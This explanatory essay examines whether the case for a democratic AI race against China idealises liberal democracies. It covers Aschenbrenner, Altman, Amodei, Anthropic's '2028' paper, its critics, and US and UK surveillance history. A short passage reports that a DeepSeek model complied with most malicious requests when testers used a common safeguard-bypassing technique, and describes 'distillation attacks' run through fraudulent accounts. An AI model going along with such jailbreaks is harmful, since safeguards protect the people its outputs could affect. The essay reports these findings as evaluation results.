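# Are Liberal Democracies Idealised in the Case for an AI Race?

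## What is the argument that democracies must lead in AI?

The democratic-lead argument is that democracies should develop and deploy the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before authoritarian states do, because democracies will use it better. In practice, the democracies are the United States and its allies, and the authoritarian state is nearly always China. A US government commission made the argument in 2021, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, have since made versions of it. American officials and companies now cite the need to stay ahead of China to defend faster AI development and limits on chip sales to Chinese firms.

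### The terms

A liberal democracy holds free and fair elections, and its courts, legislature and individual rights also limit what the government may do. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections too, but has weaker limits on the government between them. In an autocracy, or authoritarian state, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and the rulers face few independent checks. China, under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), is an autocracy in this sense. Advocates of a democratic lead mostly write just "democracies", a term that can include states that still hold elections but have lost many of their checks on power.

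Civil liberties are protections against one's government, such as freedom of speech and religion, the right to protest, the right to a fair trial, and privacy from arbitrary searches. Human rights are broader and belong to every person, citizen or foreigner. They include the right to life, freedom from torture, and rights to education and an adequate standard of living. A government can protect its own citizens' freedom of speech and still violate the human rights of people it detains or bombs abroad, so a good record on civil liberties does not by itself show a good record on human rights.

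Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI race is a competition between states or companies to reach the most advanced AI first, in which they give up some caution. For example, a company might release a model before it has finished testing it. Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad, which in this debate mainly means limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to supply the processing power, known as "compute", for training and running frontier models.

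### From the 2021 commission to the White House plan

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 people from business, universities, technology and national security, sent its final report to Congress and the president in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* is mostly about money and organisation. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, noting that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. But they also described the contest with China as "a values competition". They called China's use of AI on its own people "a chilling precedent" and said it was increasingly using AI for surveillance and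 repression abroad. They wanted the United States to win the competition and to work with other democracies on privacy-protecting standards, though they warned that technology might erode democracy as well as reinforce it. In a later chapter, the NSCAI proposed that the United States and its allies offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure, arguing that China was using such projects to export authoritarianism.

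Leopold Aschenbrenner made a military case for democratic leadership in 2024. He had worked on the safety of superintelligence at OpenAI until the company fired him in April of that year, and he later founded an AI investment fund, according to a reading guide from Aalborg University. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will hold a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated researchers could do decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the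 leader disable a rival's nuclear weapons. A dictator with that power could also become impossible to remove, he argues, because robotic police and soldiers would never join a coup or a rebellion. He favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes, not only because "our values are better".

He also answers the worry that racing is itself dangerous. If the United States is only two months ahead, he reasons, it has no margin for safety, and both sides will rush for fear of the other. If it is two years ahead, it can use part of that lead to make sure its systems are under control, say by pausing for six months at a critical point. He thinks a treaty is fanciful until the United States is clearly going to win, because when a few months' advantage is worth so much, a government has too much to gain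 by secretly breaking its word. Once the outcome is clear, he expects China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation in exchange for noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented a similar choice in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, which Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. In one future, which he called "democratic AI", the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open access to it. In the other, "authoritarian AI", authoritarian governments use AI to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. He warned that authoritarian governments with the lead could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over user data, and could develop a new generation of cyberweapons. He asked for tighter security, much more infrastructure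 such as data centres and power plants, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new bodies to set international norms. The word "democratic" in "democratic AI" describes the political system in which the companies work, which Altman credited with giving them their lead, and none of his four steps would put the AI itself under voters' control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a fuller strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sees no strong reason why AI should inherently favour democracy or peace, and he thinks that better propaganda and surveillance may well help autocrats. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Under what he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply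 of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and would share the benefits of AI (the carrot) with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The remaining adversaries would be isolated until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. The result might be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Amodei concedes that democracies often break their promises to their own citizens. In January 2026, as The Decoder reported, he argued that they should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

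In a ChinaTalk interview, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after warning for years about races between AI developers. Amodei replied that the two positions were not really opposed. He argued that if the United States and China stay level at every stage, both have a rational motive to keep pushing the technology forward, and that whether Chinese developers stay near the frontier depends on how many chips they can get. On this reasoning, export controls are a way to keep the race from becoming close. After the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Amodei's company, Anthropic, called the meeting a missed opportunity and listed the need for democracies to keep the lead first among the subjects for the next one.

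The Trump White House's *Winning the Race* (July 2025) keeps the race and the alliance but gives different reasons for them. In the plan's introduction, three of the president's advisers write that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. They promise that winning will bring prosperity and security to the American people, and do not use the word "democracy". The administration discusses values later in the plan, in terms of free speech. It wants the government to buy only from developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias", and wants federal researchers to test Chinese models for censorship and CCP talking points. It also calls for open models "founded on American values", which anyone can download and modify.

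Abroad, *America's AI Action Plan* combines tighter enforcement of chip controls with a push to sell American AI. According to a passage quoted by Axios in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), the plan is for the United States to export its full range of AI technology, from chips to standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". On its web page for the plan, the White House writes of turning the present American advantage into "an enduring global alliance". Amodei had wanted a coalition of democracies that would ask its partners to help promote democracy, whereas the condition in the passage Axios quoted is willingness to join the American side.

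### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed recent statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. The paper's central claim is that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for the technology, which will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to have that responsibility. It focuses on the CCP, which it considers the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and says it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people.

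The paper's main reason for fearing authoritarian AI is that governments may no longer need people to carry out repression. Historically, Anthropic writes, authoritarian rule has had a limited reach because it depended on "human enforcers" to watch and punish the population. AI may let governments automate that work on a far greater scale. The company's example is Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to control ethnic minorities. Frontier AI, it argues, would make such a system cheaper to run and harder to escape, and China already sells similar technology to other autocrats. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had used the same mechanism to reach a different conclusion. He worried mainly about how long a dictatorship could last once its enforcers could no longer turn against it, rather than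 how many people it could control, which is Anthropic's main concern.

Anthropic gives two further reasons, one military and one about safety. For the first, it cites its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. On safety, Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip tests before release, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also regards Chinese laboratories as less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing centre also found that one model from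 the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

Anthropic puts the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and thinks it depends mostly on chips. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close because they smuggle chips, rent them in data centres outside China, and carry out what it calls "distillation attacks", using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. Some observers object that export controls will only push China to make its own chips or find cleverer methods that need fewer of them. Anthropic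 replies that China began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. It adds that researchers find cleverer methods by running experiments, which also take computing power, so the side with more chips should pull further ahead in methods too.

The two scenarios depend on what Washington does about this. In the scenario Anthropic wants, policymakers close the loopholes, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use that lead to set rules and norms. American AI runs most of the world economy, and outside China, Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. More countries join the American side because it is ahead, which widens the market for American AI and strengthens the coalition that sets the norms. The lead also gives the United States leverage to win Beijing's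 cooperation on AI governance and trade.

In the other scenario, policymakers leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models in 2028 are only a few months behind, which hardly matters because the Chinese state and economy have adopted AI faster. The Chinese military has stronger cyber forces and has broken into more infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Cheap, good-enough Chinese data centres spread, especially in the poorer markets of the Global South, and give the CCP influence there.

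To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more money to enforce them, and an end to remote access through foreign data centres. It also wants the government to punish distillation, and suggests that Congress could state in law that it is illegal. It wants the Trump administration to continue promoting American AI abroad. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. It dislikes the word "race" because a race ends with a winner, and it expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and "resilience", meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic change. Anthropic calls resilience important but does not discuss it in the rest of the paper.

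### The argument in six premises

These writers differ in emphasis, and none of them sets out every step. The full argument needs six premises:

1. The leader in AI will shape the rules for its use and will hold great power over everyone else.
2. Democracies respect rights at home.
3. Democracies would use the power that AI gives them well abroad.
4. The democracies that lead will stay democracies.
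5. China would do much worse with the same lead.
6. Racing secures the lead at an acceptable risk.

If all six are true, it follows that democracies should try to develop and deploy the most advanced AI first.

The power in the first premise can take several forms. Aschenbrenner means weapons, while the White House means standards and markets. Others think that AI models will carry their developers' values. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who said that China "will program the AI with Chinese values". An advocate of any of these views still needs the remaining premises, because whether a lead in AI is good depends on how the leader uses it.

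Respect for rights at home and good conduct abroad are separate premises because they concern different people. American voters can punish a government that spies on them, but the people over whom Amodei's coalition would hold military superiority have no vote in its elections. The case for trusting the coalition with that power therefore needs another basis, such as its members' values or their interest in keeping partners. Altman's expectation that the United States and its allies will spread the benefits of AI is also a premise about conduct abroad.

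The premise these writers argue for least is that the leading democracies will remain democracies. Anthropic's favourable scenario assumes it. In that scenario, American models in 2028 carry democratic values and protect civil liberties, but the company says little about what would keep the governments behind them answerable to voters in later years. Aschenbrenner comes closer to addressing the question. He writes that superintelligence will give whoever holds it the power to crush dissent, and he hopes that Americans will resist the temptation and rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US constitution.

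The fifth premise compares democracies with China. An advocate can grant that democracies sometimes behave badly, as long as China would behave much worse with the same power. The sixth premise concerns how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of the lead, which depends on how much worse China would be. If a Chinese lead meant a permanent worldwide dictatorship and an American lead meant freedom, many people would accept some added chance of an AI disaster to make sure the United States came first. If the two outcomes were only slightly different, the same added chance would not be worth accepting.

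Critics who say the argument idealises liberal democracies mainly dispute premises 2 to 4, which concern how democracies treat people at home, how they treat people abroad, and whether they will last. These objections also affect premises 5 and 6, because the worse democracies are likely to behave, the smaller the difference between an American lead and a Chinese one, and the less risk is justified in racing.

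## Do its authors idealise democracies, and what do critics object to?

A writer can idealise democracies by describing them as better than they are, or by leaving out faults that matter to the argument. The best-known advocates of a democratic lead rarely claim that democracies are blameless, and two of them write that an elected government could use advanced AI against its own people. Omissions are more common, and Anthropic's *2028* is the clearest example.

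### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei concede

Aschenbrenner favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he hopes for a future that lets "radically different values flourish". This defence does not require Americans to be virtuous, since a country with a poor record could still be the better leader if its people can notice their mistakes and change course. But the institutions that allow correction must survive, and he offers little more than hope that they will. He is much more emphatic about the rival. In his own summary, which appears in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, the free world's "very survival" is at stake in the race.

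Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He ranks the actors he fears might use powerful AI to seize or keep power, and puts "democracies competitive in AI" second, behind the CCP and ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come fourth. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the population. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for policing at home. He worries that a government could get round such safeguards because AI tools need so few people to run them, and adds that some of the safeguards are already "gradually eroding in some democracies", without naming the countries. He expects AI to make dictatorships worse for much the same reason. In both kinds of state,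 AI removes the check that comes from needing people's cooperation, though democracies start with more of the other checks on power.

Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He therefore proposes limits on how they use AI, and considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He does not think existing law is enough to prevent them. The US government could probably record every conversation people hold in public without violating the constitution. Nobody could sort through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

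He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that gives strategic advice, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to call AI companies a risk. He writes that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state but could use their products to brainwash millions of users. He suggests that they publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile military hardware.

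These are large concessions about how democracies treat people at home and whether they will last (premises 2 and 4), but Amodei concedes less about their conduct abroad (premise 3). His strict limit on surveillance applies to domestic surveillance, and he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He thinks a coalition with the strongest AI could contain autocracies, but he says little about how it might mistreat foreigners. However, he proposes an international taboo that would treat some large-scale AI surveillance and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. That could protect people everywhere if the leading democracies also accepted it for their own operations overseas.

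### What the 2028 paper leaves out

Four months later, Anthropic left nearly all of this out of *2028*. The paper describes how the CCP censors speech, represses dissidents and hacks foreign governments, but it mentions no rights abuses by democracies. It names Amodei's January essay once, for the claim that AI will transform the economy and society, but does not repeat the essay's warning about democratic governments or its limits on surveillance and propaganda.

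Some of the wording implies that only authoritarian states abuse AI. In the favourable scenario, the leading systems are "shaped by democratic values" and make it harder for authoritarian states to infringe on rights. Anthropic does not say whether these systems would also make it harder for elected governments to do so. It calls the American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression", evidently meaning aggression by other countries. The company also attaches no human rights conditions to the AI exports it wants the Trump administration to promote.

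Anthropic could reply that the paper is about competition with China, and that its chief executive, Amodei, had already covered the danger of an American government misusing AI. That is a fair defence of the pages on the CCP, which can be accurate without a matching list of American misdeeds. It is less convincing for the two scenarios, which the paper uses to show what is at stake in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Readers cannot judge those stakes without knowing how an American government might misuse its lead, a danger Amodei considers serious enough to suggest amending the constitution.

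### The missing record

Critics who object to omission say that advocates compare China's actual conduct with democratic principles instead of democratic conduct. This objection mainly challenges premises 2 to 4. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, discusses the claim that AI is better developed in the West because people there can seek legal redress, for example if a company uses their data without permission. She answers that President Trump was threatening to ignore federal court rulings that limited his power, so "the democratic pedestal may be crumbling". If a president can disregard the courts, the advocate's reason for preferring a democracy becomes weaker. However, Povolny cites only a threat to ignore rulings, and she words her conclusion cautiously.

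Povolny also compares how two AI models handled political questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In January 2025, Google's Gemini listed human rights abuses by China's leader, Xi Jinping, but would not answer similar questions about the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the time she published in February, Gemini had stopped answering questions about any political figure. She concludes that private companies, like authoritarian governments, make opaque decisions about what people can find out. This comparison is less damaging to democracies than her point about the courts, because a company avoiding political topics is less serious than a state punishing people for discussing them.

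In Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson makes a similar complaint about foreign policy, reducing Amodei's worldview to "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)". This is unfair to Amodei, who ranks democracies as the second-greatest danger. It is more accurate about relations between states, where Amodei does divide the world into democracies to arm and autocracies to contain.

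Leaving out democracies' record is a serious fault only if including it would change the conclusion. An advocate can still rely on premise 5, but that premise compares democracies with China, and a proper comparison needs evidence about both.

### Are there only two possible futures?

In late May 2026, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven assumptions of the *2028* paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The fourth is that only two scenarios are possible, so people must either support Anthropic's leadership or accept authoritarian AI. He calls this a false dichotomy and compares it to religious fanaticism: "We are good, everyone else is evil."

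Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a real concern, but objects that it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched worldwide. He sees this as technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines a society's politics. Many people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks Anthropic is repeating their mistake in the other direction. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect a network built on Chinese principles to increase repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

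Yoo and Mueller's argument bears on premise 1, that the leader's values will spread, and on premise 5. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks Chinese AI would turn democracies into dictatorships, but a weaker reply to Anthropic's main fear, because they make an exception for governments that are already authoritarian. Anthropic means those governments when it says that Chinese exports help autocrats stifle dissent. Better tools could well lead them to repress more.

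ChinAI also questions whether there will be one American and one Chinese system to choose between. The American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek R1 with extra training to remove censorship. Ding does not write out any alternative scenarios, though he says in a footnote that doing so would be useful. *2028* has no scenario in which American models stay far ahead and an American government uses them in the ways Amodei warned about.

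Ding also questions how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. Anthropic writes that a regime could field a new military capability in weeks, but Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of export controls, such as encouraging China to build its own chip industry, matter more.

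He also disputes the claim, used to support premise 6, that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of AI races. In that model, when teams keep their progress private, adding competitors increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. He adds that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation with China that Anthropic says it wants.

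A reader of ChinAI replied that Ding does not take seriously the chance that AI will improve massively in a short time. Ding's treatment of that possibility is the weakest part of his critique. On AI that helps to build better AI, he relies on the experience of three OpenAI engineers who for a while spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, which is weak evidence about much more capable systems. But his objection to having only two scenarios does not depend on slow progress. Fast progress would make the outcome matter more without showing that an American lead must turn out well.

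*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) also objects to treating racing and losing as the only two options. A user called GideonF posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many of whose users work on AI safety. It draws on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears about how great powers have dealt with threats to all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons. Sears found that when governments treated such a threat as a matter of national survival, they tended to compete for advantage instead of restraining themselves together. GideonF counts 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and argues that Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about the race he claims to describe.

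One reader replied that this criticism ignores Aschenbrenner's argument about the incentive to break a treaty, and that Aschenbrenner values national security as a way to safeguard humanity's future. GideonF admitted missing the passage on treaties, but answered that treating AI as a national security contest does the same harm whatever the motive. Even if a treaty were unstable, racing would not necessarily be the best option, because governments could still use ordinary regulation and safety standards, or treat AI as a common danger without signing an agreement.

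In the same discussion, GideonF doubted that the American national security establishment has a good record of preserving the "raucous plurality" that Aschenbrenner values, but still guessed that it would be better for the United States and the free world to have relatively more power. *Against Aschenbrenner* is therefore mainly an attack on premise 6. Its author leans towards the advocates on premise 5, but does not think the difference is large enough to justify a race.

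In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also looks for a middle position. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei's entente strategy is meant to give democracies overwhelming superiority, but a country can defend itself without it.

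### Is AI from a democracy democratic?

In May 2025, Altman told Congress that he wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, quote him in *AI must not ignore human rights*, a 2025 commentary in the Gulf Times. They object that many people in Washington and Silicon Valley assume American technology is aligned with democratic values almost by definition, whereas new systems "don't protect human rights by default". In effect, they accuse these people of mistaking a feature of a country's government for a feature of its products. A dictator can, for example, use a camera made in a democracy to film protesters.

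The objection applies mainly to premise 3, because American companies are selling AI abroad. Givens and Kornbluh are especially concerned about "sovereign AI", in which a government develops and controls the AI systems available to its people. Such a government could quickly turn those systems into instruments of state power, wherever the technology came from. Givens and Kornbluh note that neither the Trump administration's AI plan nor its earlier announcements mentioned human rights.

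The critics propose a fairly ordinary remedy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights already require companies to avoid infringing on rights and to address the harms they cause. Most large companies in other industries know they should assess a new system's effects on human rights before deploying it, and write safeguards against misuse into their contracts. Some, including Coca-Cola and Volkswagen, apply such frameworks or submit to independent oversight, but most AI companies have not explicitly accepted these duties for AI. The Gulf Times commentary does not oppose an American lead. Its authors think the United States could use access to its technology as leverage for human rights, which would give advocates of a lead a better reason to expect good results than the developer's nationality.

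### Who benefits from talk of a race?

Critics also object that the argument serves the people who make it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the US government and large technology companies of using fear of China to win over Americans critical of AI's rapid expansion. An earlier Common Dreams article, *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech*, applies this criticism to data centres and argues that Silicon Valley is really racing itself. Povolny likewise thinks profit is the main force behind the race, though she adds that the CCP has its own interest in promoting DeepSeek as proof of Chinese strength. Lawfare describes how lobbyists have also used the race to oppose state AI laws.

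After Amodei's January essay, The Decoder reported that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration enforcement agency track migrants.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, offer a more careful version of the objection. They compared how US officials, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under US export controls. US officials took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua took it as evidence that they had failed and were forcing Chinese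 firms to innovate. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price.

From this, Liu and Widder conclude that talking about a race partly creates it. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and cite the results as proof that the race exists. For instance, R1 seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, yet US officials argued that this made it even more important to build data centres faster. If Liu and Widder are right, premise 6 is harder to defend, because racing provokes some of the competition it is supposed to answer. But they find that officials in both countries do this, so their study does not show that democracies are worse than China in this respect.

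A company can profit from saying something true, so a profit motive does not refute any of the six premises. American companies also do not all gain from the same policy. Anthropic wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia would lose customers if that happened. Self-interest is mainly a reason to ask for evidence. Anthropic sells AI to the US military, so its word alone is not enough reason to believe that the American government would use a lead well.

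### Which texts idealise democracies?

The charge of idealising democracies fits *2028* best. It also fits Altman's 2024 description of a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, which leaves out elected governments that use AI to repress people.

The charge of idealising democracies fits Aschenbrenner only in part. He does not claim that Americans have the right values, and he sees that superintelligence would tempt whoever controls it. But he relies heavily on old institutions to withstand a power that he thinks could defeat any army or rebellion.

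In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes abuses within democracies in more detail than some of his critics do, so the charge that he idealises democracies is weak on domestic matters. It is stronger against his view of foreign policy. The NSCAI's leaders also warned in 2021 that technology could erode democracy, so they did not treat its survival as certain. The Trump White House hardly idealises democracies, because it justifies the race by American prosperity and security and does not promise that a democratic lead will be good for everyone else.

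## How have democracies watched their own residents?

Premise 2 of the democratic-lead argument is that democracies respect rights at home. The United States and Britain have both watched their own residents in ways that courts later ruled unlawful, and American agencies are now using AI to link more records than clerks could compare by hand. Defenders of a democratic lead can fairly reply that journalists, judges and legislators exposed several of these programmes and cut them back. The strength of that reply depends on how long exposure took and what the agencies kept afterwards.

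### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

From 1956 to 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret operations to disrupt political groups inside the United States. The bureau started with the Communist Party and later targeted civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan, the Black Panthers and opponents of the Vietnam War. Besides watching these groups, agents forged letters to set members against each other. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself.

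The public learned of the programme because activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. The FBI closed COINTELPRO the next month. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. According to its 1976 report, FBI headquarters had created over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from American companies.

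Hardly anyone went to court over COINTELPRO, though in 1986 a federal judge ordered the government to pay the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 for disrupting it, breaking into its offices and planting informers. The changes to the law mattered more. Congress created permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires agents to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

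### What Snowden revealed

In June 2013, journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The first was a secret FISA court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The NSA had collected such records in bulk since 2001, with the FISA court's approval from 2006. The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and accepted that nearly all Americans' calls could be relevant. Three months before the leak, Senator Ron Wyden had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly".

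In 2014 a US government privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection the next month. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those linked to particular suspects. It stopped making these requests in 2019, and the power expired in 2020. This is probably the best example for defenders of democracy, because the programme ended.

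Edward Snowden's documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtains emails and other messages from American internet companies such as Google and Microsoft. It relies on Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The government counted 89,138 targets for 2013 and 349,823 for 2025, nearly four times as many.

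Snowden's documents also showed that the British agency GCHQ was tapping the cables that carry internet traffic into and out of Britain. Civil liberties groups and journalists took the government to the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2021, the court ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that Britain had violated the rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The judges objected that a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. They also objected that officials did not have to tell the minister which categories of search terms they would use, or get approval inside the agency before searching for a particular person.

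But the court accepted bulk interception itself, provided that states put safeguards on it at every stage. By the time the court condemned the old rules, eight years after the leak, Parliament had already replaced them with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a judicial commissioner must approve the warrants. GCHQ could therefore continue bulk interception under the new law.

### Searches of Americans' messages under Section 702

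When the NSA collects a foreigner's messages under Section 702, it also collects the other half of the conversation, which may come from an American. The FBI, NSA and CIA can then search what they hold, without a warrant, for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. Critics call this a backdoor search, because agents would need a court order to wiretap the same person directly. The FBI has run such searches on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement.

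The latest official counts come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. They are in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms for Americans, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
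| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |

The FBI's reporting years run from December to November. Its count for 2022 was 119,383, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, so the count fell by 94% in three years. ODNI attributes the drop to tighter controls and to agents' caution in applying a 2024 law that barred most FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI also overcounts searches about Americans in one respect, because if an agent runs a batch of 50 and only one concerns an American, the bureau records all 50.

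However, the FBI has also left searches out of its count. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the bureau was running a "filtering" tool that searched Section 702 data without counting the searches, recording the reasons or getting approval. The department reported that it had shut the tool down in early 2025. In March 2026 the FISA court issued a classified opinion. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the court found that the FBI had been using another such tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. As a result, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the fall in reported searches since 2023 is real.

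Wyden (2026), who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also warned colleagues in an April letter that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, for people such as politicians, journalists and activists, had more than tripled in a year. He wrote that the FBI would not explain why. He gave no totals, so the rise may have started from a small number. The bureau's deputy director must approve these searches. When an inspector general asked the FBI to keep a spreadsheet of all the requests, it refused, saying this would take additional resources.

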